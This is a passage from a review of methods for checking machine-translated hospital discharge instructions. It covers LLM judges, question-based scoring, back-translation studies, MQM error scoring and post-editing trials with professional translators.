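| GPT-5.4 with an older, short prompt | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 with the researchers' prompt and examples | 75% | 64% |
| Three LLMs, with another LLM call to merge their lists | 82% | 71% |

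The combined judge found more of an expert's severe errors than a second expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost. The increase from 45% to 75% came without changing the model, so the prompt matters a great deal. In an earlier experiment with GPT-5.2, adding short examples of each type of error to detailed definitions raised the share of severe errors found from 42% to 53%. Worked examples helped only when several experts had agreed on the markings. With examples from WMT's ordinary annotations, the judge did slightly worse than with none. A hospital that wants a judge for discharge sheets should therefore have its own translators agree on a few marked sheets and put those in the prompt.

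None of this text was medical, and the main test covered one language pair, with a check on five others. Still, the result is strong enough that the general claim that LLM judges can't find errors is out of date, though the combined judge missed about one in five of the severe errors an expert marked.

It is less clear how well judges perform in other languages. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that large LLMs were strong at ranking whole translation systems, while older metrics that use a reference translation did better on single segments. They also call reliability across languages a major challenge. According to the subtitle of the 2026 findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), compact open models are competitive at quality evaluation. That would help hospitals that cannot send patients' text to an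 outside company.

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) reports that judges grading a whole text at once often miss more errors as the text gets longer. To address this, the paper shows the judge the full document but has it grade one sentence at a time. The paper also warns that judges occasionally fail to penalise omissions, so it separately compares the lengths of source and translation.

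### Scoring by question and answer

AskQE takes a more direct approach to the question a nurse would ask, which is whether a patient who relied on the translation would know the same things as a patient who read the English. The general idea is old, since researchers were giving readers comprehension tests on machine translations by 1993. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, automated it for people who cannot read the target language. For each English sentence, the program works as follows:

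1. An LLM lists the separate facts in the sentence, about 3.6 on average.
2. A second model discards any "fact" that the sentence does not support, which leaves about 3.1.
3. An LLM writes questions that the sentence answers, guided by those facts.
4. It answers each question from the English source.
5. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the LLM answers the same questions from that version.
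6. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is, from 0 to 1, and averages the results.

Suppose the source is "Stop the ibuprofen and take one 500 mg paracetamol tablet every six hours with food", and the translation changes "with food" to "without food". The program might generate questions about which medicine to stop, how strong the tablet is, how often to take it, and whether to take it with food. The answers from the source and the translation match for the first three questions, which each score 1. The answers to the last question are "yes" and "no", so it scores 0, and a nurse can see from them what is wrong.

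But the average is 0.75. In the researchers' test on biomedical text, translations whose worst error was trivial averaged 0.736, and those with a critical error averaged 0.688. A single cut-off on the average would therefore accept the wrong food instruction, and would generally separate critical errors from trivial ones poorly.

The biomedical test used translations from English into five languages, with errors marked by professional translators. AskQE's scores followed the translators' judgments more closely than three other automatic methods did, but the correlation was only 0.265 (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation). The researchers also simulated accepting or rejecting each translation. AskQE's decisions matched those based on the translators' markings 75.8% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for the trained quality estimation programs.

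That advantage may be smaller than it looks. A cruder version rejected a translation only when more than a set number of answers differed. With the limit at five, it was right 74.2% of the time. The program asked only 3.4 questions per segment on average, so this version must have accepted nearly every translation. Most of the translations were evidently acceptable, so a rule that accepts almost all of them is right most of the time but catches hardly any of the bad ones.

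In a separate test with inserted errors, AskQE gave clearly lower scores to altered meanings (0.50) than to spelling mistakes (0.82), but it had difficulty with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". Its questions come from the source, so no question covers a freestanding sentence that the translation has invented. The useful output is the list of answers that differ, and someone still has to look for additions separately.

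### The Colorado study

William Mundo and colleagues at the University of Colorado compared automatic scores with clinicians' reviews of translated emergency department instructions. Their abstract appears in *Equity, Access, and Digital Inclusion*, the programme of a May 2026 session of the American Medical Informatics Association. They had two LLMs, GPT-o3-mini and a Qwen model, translate English discharge instructions from MIMIC, a research collection of hospital records, into Spanish. They then translated the Spanish back into English and computed BLEU and several other similarity scores. An LLM judge also graded the translations on seven aspects of quality, including accuracy, fluency and terminology.

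The judge's average grades were between 4.87 and 4.99 on a six-point scale. A bilingual clinician read 20 of the translations and found 19 acceptable. A second clinician graded the same aspects as the judge. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.64 for local conventions, such as date formats, but 0.27 for accuracy and 0.24 for fluency.

The judge and the clinician therefore agreed least on two of the aspects that matter most. But kappa can be low when nearly all the grades are the same, even if the raters usually agree, and the judge's averages suggest that its grades varied little. Also, with one failure in 20, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.

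*Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026), the university's own account, makes the stronger claim that the automatic scores frequently failed to identify mistranslated medicine instructions, mistakes in negation and urgency, and the omission of advice on when to return. Yanjun Gao, one of the researchers, gives "take with food" becoming "do not take with food" as an example of an error that can still score acceptably, and the BLEU calculation above shows why. Gao's team adds that general embedding models may not distinguish "daily" from "twice daily". Neither account gives the number of such errors or their scores. The study is good evidence that a high average grade from a judge does not guarantee that a clinician will agree, but it provides little evidence of how often the scores miss dangerous errors.

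### Averages and pass marks

Many scoring programs cannot take a whole document. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports this limit for long web pages and uses LLM judges for them instead. The usual solution is to average the scores of individual sentences, but this creates a new problem.

Suppose a hospital accepts any sheet with an average of at least 0.95. A sheet has 40 sentences, of which 39 score 0.98. The other, which tells the patient to stop a blood thinner, is badly wrong and scores 0.60. The average is

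$$\frac{39 \times 0.98 + 0.60}{40} = 0.97$$

and the sheet passes. It would pass even if the wrong sentence scored 0, because the average would still be about 0.956. Three sentences at 0.60 would pass too, and only a fourth would bring the sheet below the mark. The longer the sheet, the less each error counts, although a longer sheet is more likely to contain one.

The simple fix is to apply the pass mark to each sentence and report the lowest score as well as the average. This catches the blood thinner sentence, but it would miss a sentence with one wrong digit that scored 0.97, and the COMET results suggest that this can happen.

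Averages are much better for comparing systems, since small errors in the scores tend to cancel out over hundreds of sentences. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, a study of Galen's Greek, most automatic scores ranked Gemini first, Claude second and ChatGPT third, as did the experts' MQM scores. A hospital can use average scores in the same way to choose between two vendors or to check whether an update has made its system worse. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* describes a hospital roadmap that uses a version of chrF and COMET for frequent monitoring, while translators periodically grade a sample by hand.

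Scores are also useful for choosing which translations to check first. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three LLMs translate 15,493 passages of Pali scripture and compared five ways of predicting, without a human translation, which translations contained major errors. The best was a score from a panel of stronger LLMs. In a sample of 3,000 translations, reading the 10% that the panel rated riskiest would have caught 81.6% of the major errors. LLMs labelled the errors in that sample with the help of a human translation, so the figure partly measures agreement between models. However, the panel's score was also the best predictor on 500 translations that Metzger labelled by hand.

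If the same rate held for discharge sheets, which nobody has tested, a translator checking a set of 1,000 sentences with 20 major errors would need to read 100 sentences and would find about 16 of the errors. The other four would be in unread sentences whose scores looked fine.

Metzger also tried judges about as strong as the translating models, and they did clearly worse. A hospital that already translates with the best available model may have no stronger model to use as a judge. Combining judges from different developers is the obvious alternative, since the merged lists did well in Russian.

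Before relying on any score, a hospital can test it by inserting errors into approved translations. Its translators take 30 of these, change a dose in some, remove a "not" from others and delete a warning from the rest, then check which versions score below the pass mark. This takes an afternoon and shows which kinds of error the score misses in the language tested. Even if all 30 altered versions fail, the true miss rate for such errors could be as high as about 10%, so a translator should still read every line about starting, stopping or dosing a medicine, whatever its score.

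## Checking by back-translation

A clinician who reads no Chinese can check a Chinese discharge sheet by having software translate it back into English and comparing the result with the original. Many already do this, since translation websites reverse direction with one click. Back-translation exposes many serious errors, but it misses some and can make good translations look wrong. How often it fails in either way depends on the software used to translate back into English and on how the reader compares the two English texts.

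### What the return trip hides and invents

Back-translation turns the English source into another language, such as Spanish, and then turns that translation back into English. The reader compares only the two English texts, so a difference between them could come from either translation, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

Suppose the Spanish translation of "Do not take ibuprofen" has lost its "no" and now tells patients to take the drug. An accurate back-translation gives "Take ibuprofen", and the reader catches the error. But if the rest of the sheet is about kidney disease, the model may hide the error by writing "Do not take ibuprofen", because that sentence is more likely in that context. Harold Somers described this problem in 2005, showing that a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" could come back as perfect English, as Oksanen recounts in *INVAR-Agri* (2026).

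Back-translation can also introduce errors that were not in the translation. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, give the example of a patient who had fainted after staff placed an IV. The sentence came back from Chinese as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so the change from past to present probably happened in the back-translation, but a reader could easily attribute it to the Chinese translation.

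Oksanen measured how often an error remains after back-translation, using operator manuals for farm machinery. The test used 5,332 passages from published translations in 24 languages, and each passage had one planted error. A small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, was told to translate them into English exactly and correct nothing, and a program checked whether the planted error appeared in the English. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test. The table leaves out errors that removed a condition, such as "after cleaning", because the program could not judge them reliably.

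| Planted error | Example | Visible with the ordinary model | Visible after training on the manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 85 Nm becomes 85 N | 100% | 88% |
| Number | 30 hours becomes 300 hours | 97% | 93% |
| Weakened obligation | "must" becomes "should" | 94% | 30% |
| Lost negation | "must not" becomes "may" | 85% | 66% |
| Opposite word | "switch off" becomes "switch on" | 70% | 60% |

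Most errors were still visible in the ordinary model's English back-translations, but 15% of the lost negations and 30% of the reversed words were not. The same kind of program also flagged 24% of the untouched passages, so a reader would have had to check many doubtful alarms.

Training raised the back-translations' chrF score, which measures shared characters, from 51 to 71, but made them less useful for finding errors. The score rose largely because the model had learned the manufacturer's standard English sentences and reproduced them. In one Estonian passage, Oksanen had weakened "must" to "should", and the trained model restored the "must". In 40% of the training pairs with an obligation in the English, a faithful back-translation would not have contained one, so the model learned to add it. A hospital that has customised a translation system with its own discharge sheets should therefore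 back-translate with a different system that has not been customised. Nobody has run this test on medical text, but discharge sheets are just as repetitive as manuals.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, are more optimistic. They read the intermediate translations of stronger LLMs and found that the models often carried awkward or overly literal phrasing back into English instead of smoothing it out, because they had been told to translate faithfully. This fits the results for Oksanen's ordinary model. But Skorobogat and colleagues give no counts, and clumsy wording is a different problem from a reversed instruction. A larger model also knows more medicine, which could make it more likely to correct an implausible dose.

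### What physicians did with it

Mehandru and colleagues ran a randomized study with 65 physicians who read no Chinese. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge instructions into Simplified Chinese. They favoured complex sentences and words with several meanings, so errors were more common than in ordinary discharge instructions. Three bilingual physicians judged that 15 of the translations conveyed the English meaning and 13 did not, and agreed on a clinical risk rating for each.

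Every participant first judged all 28 sentences without help, saying whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. Then 35 participants judged the same sentences again with Google Translate's own back-translation, and the other 30 did so with a label based on a quality estimation score. The label marked the translation as consistent with the source, as keeping most of the meaning, or as keeping only some of it.

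The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards correct decisions and penalises confident mistakes. For $S$ sentences, with confidence $c_s$ on sentence $s$, it is

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{100}{S} \sum_{s} \pm \frac{c_s}{5}$$

with a plus sign for a correct decision and a minus sign for a wrong one. A physician who is right about 60% of the sentences and always reports a confidence of 3 scores 12. The labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation barely moved it, from 7.9 to 8.6.

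The order was reversed on the most dangerous sentences. The table shows the percentage of physicians who made the right decision on six of the sentences.

| Subject of the instruction | Risk of the Chinese version | With back-translation | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting two epilepsy drugs, plus a week of a third | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doxycycline twice a day and Keflex four times a day | High | 94% | 53% |
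| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Fainting caused by a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No drinking or driving while taking Norco, an opioid | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The labels explain much of the gap. The program gave the epilepsy sentence its lowest grade, and most physicians rejected the translation. It gave the antibiotic and knee sentences the middle grade, which meant that most of the meaning had survived, and about half or more of the physicians were willing to hand those translations over. It graded two of the nine translations with moderate or greater risk as fully consistent. A physician looking at a back-translation could see what was wrong with the sentence.

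Some of back-translation's advantage may come from making physicians more suspicious. A physician who refused every translation would have caught all 13 bad ones, but would also have refused all 15 good ones. The label group did better on the good translations, which put it ahead overall. On a real sheet, where most sentences are right, making clinicians doubt good sentences would be a bigger drawback than it was here. Still, for a line about antibiotics, an unnecessary call to an interpreter is a much smaller problem than giving the patient a wrong instruction.

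After the study, the physicians rated their confidence in using each tool at work. The labels scored 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6, although back-translation had caught more of the harmful errors.

The study covers one language and one translation system, from 2023 or earlier, which translated in both directions. Physicians read isolated sentences, always judging them first without help, and the labels came from a quality estimation program that is now several years old. The GPT-5.4 judges described earlier find far more errors than older programs do, so labels would probably perform better today. The percentages would change with newer systems, but the difference arose because a back-translated sentence gives a physician more information than a grade, and that should still hold.

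A later study of lay readers found a smaller benefit. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether each of 20 Spanish sentences about COVID-19 was safe to share with a neighbour. Ten of the sentences were safe. Participants who saw back-translations were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 64.7% for those who saw a program's highlights of suspected errors in the Spanish and 69.3% for those who read an LLM's explanation. Those who saw AskQE's table of questions and answers did best, at 76.5%, though their lead over the back-translation group could be due to chance. Participants mostly judged good translations more accurately than bad ones.

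People also tend to trust a clean back-translation too much. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), participants produced Czech and Estonian translations of English text. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident in their translations but did not improve them.

### The Stanford round trips

The largest recent use of back-translation on medical text is in a March 2026 Stanford preprint by Anyaegbuna and colleagues. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 each translated 22 documents (vaccine information statements and cancer leaflets) into eight languages. Each model then translated its own output back into English in a separate request that did not include the original. Software compared the back-translations with the original English using BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, and LaBSE, which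 estimates similarity of meaning from 0 to 1. The researchers also had each model back-translate professional translations of the same documents.

| Model | Its own translations: LaBSE | BLEU | Professional translations: LaBSE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.987 | 68.7 | 0.942 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.957 | 64.3 | 0.940 | 55.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.940 | 54.9 | 0.934 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.921 | 61.5 | 0.928 | 48.3 |

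Anyaegbuna and colleagues conclude that frontier LLMs reliably preserve medical meaning, but the scores for the professional translations are a reason for doubt. After back-translation, each model's own translations scored 8 to 14 BLEU points higher against the English original than the professionals' did. This is probably because software keeps closer to the wording and sentence structure of the source, so back-translation recovers more of the original wording. It is unlikely that all four models translated these leaflets so much better than the professionals. *Can machine translation match human expertise?*, a study of patient questionnaires, has the same pattern. After back-translation, GPT-4's versions scored 0.81 on METEOR, another measure of word overlap, compared with 0.80 for Google Translate's and 0.76 for human translations.

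A back-translation can score well on BLEU even when the translation contains a dangerous error. Suppose a translation of "Take one 5 mg tablet twice a day and do not drink alcohol" loses the "not", and the back-translation reproduces the error. All 12 words of the back-translation appear in the original, as do ten of its 11 two-word runs, eight of its ten three-word runs and seven of its nine four-word runs. After a small penalty for being one word shorter than the original, it scores 80 out of 100.

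| Back-translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Take one 5 mg tablet twice a day and do drink alcohol | 80 |
| Take one 50 mg tablet twice a day and do not drink alcohol | 79 |
| Take one 5 mg tablet twice a day and drink alcohol | 71 |
| Take one 5 mg tablet two times a day and avoid alcohol | 40 |

Only the last line is correct, and it scores lowest. The other three also score well above the 44 to 56 that the professional translations received. That comparison is loose because these scores are for one short sentence, while the preprint's are averages over whole documents. But the error is even harder to see in a whole document. If a 300-word leaflet came back word for word except for one missing "not", its BLEU score would be above 99.

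LaBSE is designed to look past wording, so it is the better of the two, but the preprint doesn't test whether it detects a changed dose. In the closest control, the researchers shuffled the sentences of the English documents and compared them with the originals, without any translation. The shuffled documents scored 0.81 out of 1, so sentence order affects the score, but a leaflet in the wrong order can still score high. A copy with one wrong dose or one deleted "not" would have been a more useful control. The high averages are good evidence that the translations stayed on topic and kept most of their content, but they can't show that every instruction survived. The researchers say that their data do not justify relaxing human review.

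A model translating its own output back might recognize its mistakes and undo them. To test this, Anyaegbuna and colleagues had the other models, except Kimi K2, translate the texts back too, and compared 1,550 matched pairs. The average LaBSE score fell by only 0.0009, and the largest change was for Claude's translations, which dropped from 0.987 to 0.976. This is reasonable evidence that using the same model twice does not inflate the average. It does not show that the models preserve errors when translating back, because they may all "correct" the same odd instruction to the same familiar one, and LaBSE may not detect the difference.

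The preprint also treats agreement between models as evidence of accuracy. Across 1,047 comparisons, translations of the same document by two different models had an average LaBSE similarity of 0.946. The researchers argue that a model with systematic errors would have diverged from the others. That argument holds for errors peculiar to one model but not for errors the models share, and models trained on much of the same web text can all misread "hold the kidney medicine" in the same way. An average similarity also can't show whether individual words match, since two Spanish leaflets that differ only in whether they say "once" or "twice" a day are nearly identical.

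The claim that low-resource languages did as well as the others is also weaker than it looks. Their average LaBSE score was slightly higher than that of high-resource languages (0.952 against 0.948), but the researchers note that failing to find a significant difference does not prove the two are equal. They did significantly worse on COMET, which compared the translations with the professional versions (0.837 against 0.879). Tagalog translations kept 68% of the English medical terms on the researchers' list. A term left in English returns unchanged in back-translation whether or not the patient understands it, although the researchers found no link between keeping English terms and scores in the low-resource languages.

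Tests that judge the returned English for meaning do find a gap between languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, sent 100 difficult English sentences through 29 languages and back with 53 models. Three LLM judges, whose scores the researchers had checked against professional annotators, graded how much meaning survived. Quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of web text. Skorobogat and colleagues passed texts through chains of four languages before returning to English. The best model produced acceptable English 97% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages and 59% on the African and South American chains, where several models scored close to zero. Errors build up along a chain, and both tests used harder text than public medicine leaflets, so the gap on those leaflets may be smaller.

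Round-trip scores are still useful for deciding what to read first. Metzger translated 3,000 of the English versions of Pali scripture back into Pali and ranked them by how far they differed from the original. Reading the worst-scoring 20% would have caught 67% of the major errors. However, the sample contained unusually many risky passages, which makes the method look more effective than it is. A simpler score based partly on agreement with other translations did about as well. In the same study, the panel of stronger LLM judges caught more errors with half as much reading.

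### How questionnaire translators use it

Back-translation has a longer and better record in research questionnaires, where a change of wording can change the answers. *A prospective observational study of machine translation software* describes forward and backward translation as the recognised process for ensuring that translated documents are accurate. Some ethics committees ask for the same with research consent forms. People normally do both translations, and the back-translator has not seen the original. Feinberg and colleagues followed this rule when they compared a translation app with interpreters. In *Validation of the Reliability of Machine Translation for a Medical Article*, Takakusagi, Oike and colleagues (2021) had three researchers back-translate an article and three others make the comparison.

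*Questionnaires on Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes a recent French project that compared 201 back-translated expressions with the English originals. The team judged 195 equivalent and revised the other six after talking to the back-translator. Software leaves out that conversation, which lets the team ask whether the French or the back-translation caused a difference.

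People can mistake an error in the back-translation for one in the original translation. One English question began "Would you benefit from more training to", and its French translation was about whether the respondent could benefit from further training. The back-translation turned this into a question about whether more in-depth training was necessary. The team then changed the French to a question about necessity too, which seems to have moved it further from the English.

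Questionnaires, standard consent forms and a hospital's template sheets justify this effort because thousands of people will read the same text. A note that a clinician typed ten minutes before discharge cannot wait for two translators and a meeting, so the clinic has to get as much as it can from software.

### Doing it with software

The return pass should start in a fresh session. If the chat still contains the English original, the model can copy it, and the comparison is worthless. It is also sensible to use a different model that hasn't been trained on the hospital's own sheets. The Stanford results suggest that this hardly changes average scores, but it takes no extra effort and may stop a model from undoing its own mistakes. The prompt should ask for a literal translation, including every number, unit, negation and condition, and tell the model not to correct or improve anything.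 Numbering the sentences keeps the two texts aligned.

The reader should then compare the critical fields, such as drug, dose and frequency, before reading for general sense. A reader who is asked only whether the two texts "mean the same" will tend to accept fluent English. Specific questions work better, as the question table in the study by Ki and colleagues suggests:

- Which medicines does the patient start, stop or pause?
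- How much do they take, how often, and for how long?
- What must they not do, and under what conditions?
- Which symptoms mean they should call or come back?
- Who is supposed to act?

Burkert and colleagues found that current models preserve numbers and dates well but often fail to preserve who did what, so that "she dismissed his concerns" comes back as "the concerns were dismissed". The same error in a discharge sheet could make it unclear whether the clinic will call the patient or the patient must call the clinic.

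Some checks should use the translation itself. English left in the translation comes back unchanged in back-translation, so an untranslated "once a day", the most dangerous error on the Bronx pharmacy labels, might go unnoticed. Anyone can scan the page for leftover English. Back-translation could also hide number and unit errors, but digits and units are easy to compare directly. In Oksanen's test, a simple rule that did this caught every planted number and unit error. It also raised false alarms over harmless format differences, such as a space instead of a comma in a large number.

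A hospital can test back-translation before relying on it. *A prospective observational study* ran approved translations of a questionnaire back through two translation programs. A hospital can do the same with its professionally translated sheets to see how many false alarms to expect. It can also plant errors in some of the sheets, as in the test of automatic scores described earlier, to see how many back-translation fails to reveal.

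When a critical field does not match, the reader cannot tell which pass is wrong and should not guess. A phone interpreter can settle it within a minute or two by reading the foreign sentence aloud in English. Without an interpreter, the clinician can rewrite the English more plainly and repeat both passes, but if the mismatch remains, that sentence should not go to the patient. A match in every field is useful evidence that a Spanish or Chinese sheet is accurate. It is much less reassuring in Somali or Haitian Creole, where errors are far more common and the return pass is also weaker, so someone who reads the language still needs to check the sheet.

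## Expert review and correction

Software can flag possible translation errors, but someone who reads both languages has to check them and correct the real ones. Correcting a machine draft, known as post-editing, is usually faster than translating from scratch. In a 2025 test across six languages, it took less than half the time, and reviewers preferred the result more often than a professional's own translation. But in another 2025 experiment, professional translators with the source text beside them corrected fewer than half of the serious errors that researchers had planted in a machine draft.

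### Reviewers, blinding and scales

Professional translators are trained to compare a text with its source line by line. Bilingual clinicians know which doses and terms are plausible and whether an error could harm someone. Patients and family caregivers can say whether the instructions make sense to them, but a patient who reads no English cannot tell whether a clear instruction is correct. Speaking two languages does not make someone a translator, and Wu and colleagues also distinguish medical translators, who work with documents, from interpreters, who work with speech.

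Feedback from future readers can still improve a translation a good deal. In *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, a randomized study, participants at first rated the human version higher on every measure, and almost all preferred it. ChatGPT-4's version then went through face validation, a check of whether the questions are clear and make sense. Afterwards, the two versions' ratings did not differ significantly, and half of the participants preferred the human version.

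Reviewers should not know which translations came from software, because knowing could make them harsher or more lenient. Wu and colleagues also kept the purpose of their study from the translators. Blinding is hard to maintain, though. Many participants in the questionnaire study guessed correctly which version ChatGPT-4 had written, even after face validation.

Most hospital studies use five-point scales for adequacy (whether the translation keeps the information), fluency, meaning, severity (the risk of harm) and overall quality. Averaging these scores can hide a dangerous sentence. Carreras Tartak and colleagues avoided this in their Boston study by requiring further review whenever any reviewer gave a low score on any scale. That reviewer also had to explain the score in writing.

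Other studies settle disagreements between reviewers differently. The Seattle graders passed doubtful cases to two paediatricians, while some researchers average the scores. Averaging is reasonable for comparing systems, but one reviewer's serious objection should stop a sheet from going to a patient until someone has resolved it.

### Scoring with MQM

A five-point score doesn't show what is wrong with a translation, whereas MQM's error marks do. The full scheme has seven categories, such as accuracy, terminology and style, and more than 100 error types, according to Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*. They used four severity levels:

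- Neutral (0 points): a better translation exists, but this one is not wrong.
- Minor (1 point): the error does not affect understanding.
- Major (5 points): the error affects understanding, readability or relevance.
- Critical (25 points): the content is completely false or unusable.

The score is then

$$\text{score} = 100 - 100 \times \frac{\text{total points}}{\text{words in the source}}$$

Suppose a reviewer marks four errors in the Spanish translation of a 100-word sheet for a child with a fever.

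| Error | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 mL" becomes "50 mL" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Critical | 25 |
| "Offer water often" is missing | Accuracy: omission | Major | 5 |
| An unusual but understandable word for "rash" | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| A missing accent | Spelling | Minor | 1 |

The errors add up to 32 points, so the sheet scores 68. Without the tenfold overdose it would score 93. A 500-word sheet with the same four errors, including the overdose, would score 93.6, slightly higher than the short sheet without it. In a real example from Minder and colleagues, a 147-word research abstract had 16 minor and five major errors, for 41 points and a score of 72. The abstract had no critical errors, but its score is close to that of the short sheet with the overdose. A hospital that uses MQM should therefore reject any sheet with a critical error, whatever its total.

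Not every version of MQM has a critical level. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which adapted the scheme for research on machine translation, dropped it because the distinction between major and critical errors seemed too subjective for general text. The distinction is easier to make in medicine, where reviewers can ask whether an error could harm the patient.

Reviewers need a special mark for omissions because the translation has no text to highlight. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) instructs reviewers to select a placeholder word that stands for missing text. A reviewer who doesn't know about the placeholder may notice that a warning is missing but have no way to record it.

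### GPT-4o and professional translators in Spanish

The best-known medical use of MQM is by Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*. They took 20 sets of instructions written for individual children at a large US academic hospital and compared GPT-4o's Spanish translations, made in August 2024, with professional ones. Three independent medical translators marked the errors in both versions.

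Ray and colleagues used an equivalence test, deciding beforehand that a difference of up to 5 MQM points in either direction would not matter. The translations would count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval lay within that margin. The average difference was 1.6 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.5, so they passed. GPT-4o made fewer mistranslation errors than the professionals, and the reviewers preferred its version 52% of the time, which is no better than chance.

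This is good evidence that GPT-4o's ordinary Spanish was about as good as a professional's, but much weaker evidence about rare, dangerous errors. With the weights above, a single critical error across 20 texts of 100 words each would lower the average by only 1.25 points, which could easily fall within a five-point margin.

Ray and colleagues still consider human review essential, but suggest that GPT-4o could reduce the work of translating into Spanish and free resources for less common languages. Spanish translators can't take over the Somali sheets, so the money saved would help only if the hospital could find Somali translators to hire.

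### Post-editing in six languages

The most useful study of post-editing in hospitals is *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, which Ryan Brewster and colleagues published in October 2025. They chose 20 free-text discharge instructions by physicians at a Boston children's hospital. The texts averaged 75 words and required roughly a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level. Each was translated into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish in three ways: by ChatGPT-4o alone, by a professional translator alone, and by ChatGPT-4o with a professional correcting the draft. The same translation company did the professional translations and the corrections, with different people for each.

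The 42 reviewers were 12 professional linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers, with six to eight reviewers for each language. They saw the English text beside the three versions in random order, without knowing which was which. Only the linguists scored adequacy and fluency, while everyone scored meaning, severity and overall quality. The groups practised on sample translations until they agreed, then scored independently and did not reconcile differences in their scores.

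ChatGPT-4o alone did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian its average overall score was 2.4 out of 5, against 3.6 for the professional translations. It matched the professionals in Spanish and, more surprisingly, in Bengali, which has relatively little text online. Post-editing closed the gap in nearly every case. The corrected versions had higher overall scores than the professional ones in Armenian (3.9), Bengali and Spanish. Across all languages, reviewers preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional version 28.4%.

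Post-editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. The saving varied a great deal.

| Language | Post-editing (minutes) | From scratch (minutes) | Time saved | Reviewer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | 81% | 0.50 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14% | 0.77 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | 44% | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | 61% | 0.58 |
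| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | 81% | 0.61 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | 45% | 0.55 |

The Armenian saving is small enough to be chance. The poor draft probably needed so much correction that little time was left to save.

ChatGPT-4o also did badly in Somali, but the Somali editor or editors spent only 3.9 minutes per text, less than half the time spent on Spanish, where the drafts were already good. The corrected Somali versions were the only ones that Brewster and colleagues report as scoring below the professional translations on adequacy and fluency, and reviewers slightly preferred the professional versions (42.5% to 38.3%). One explanation is that the Somali editing was too light. The evidence is not conclusive, because the corrected versions matched the professional ones on meaning and severity, and the editing times may reflect the habits of a few people. Still, a hospital that sees very fast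 editing in a language where drafts are poor should have a second person check some of the sheets.

The last column gives the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely reviewers' scores agree, with 1 being perfect agreement. Brewster and colleagues call values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and every language except Armenian falls in that range. Agreement may have been highest in Armenian because the Armenian drafts were so clearly worse than the other versions. When translations are close in quality, reviewers have only small differences to judge, and a hospital most needs to judge those differences once its system is fairly good.

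The study was also limited to one simple prompt and the first answer from a model that is now two years old, so current drafts would probably need less correction. The researchers reported average scores and did not count harmful errors. Their times exclude administration and waiting, which make up most of patients' wait for a professional translation. Post-editing shortens that wait mainly by letting each translator finish more texts, about eight an hour instead of three or four at these speeds.

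Briva-Iglesias (2026) reviewed this study with others in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* and concluded that the strongest evidence favours post-editing over both unchecked AI output and fully manual translation. Briva-Iglesias also notes that translation researchers had known about these gains for years, but medical researchers apparently had not.

### Errors that post-editors miss

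The clearest evidence on missed errors comes from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, from English into Italian or Dutch, with the source text beside each draft. The researchers had secretly added 13 critical errors to the drafts. One error removed the "no" from the translation of "No significant differences were found".

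Six of the translators worked on text without highlights. The other 18 saw highlights on words that might be wrong, chosen by a quality estimation program, by the translation model's own uncertainty, or by the corrections that earlier professionals had agreed on. The table shows how often translators fixed some of the planted errors.

| Planted error | Fixed without highlights | Fixed with highlights |
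|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Reversed verb | 67% | 78% |
| Wrong term | 67% | 72% |
| Removed negation | 50% | 39% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% |
| Wrong acronym (four errors) | 4% | 37% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60–63% |

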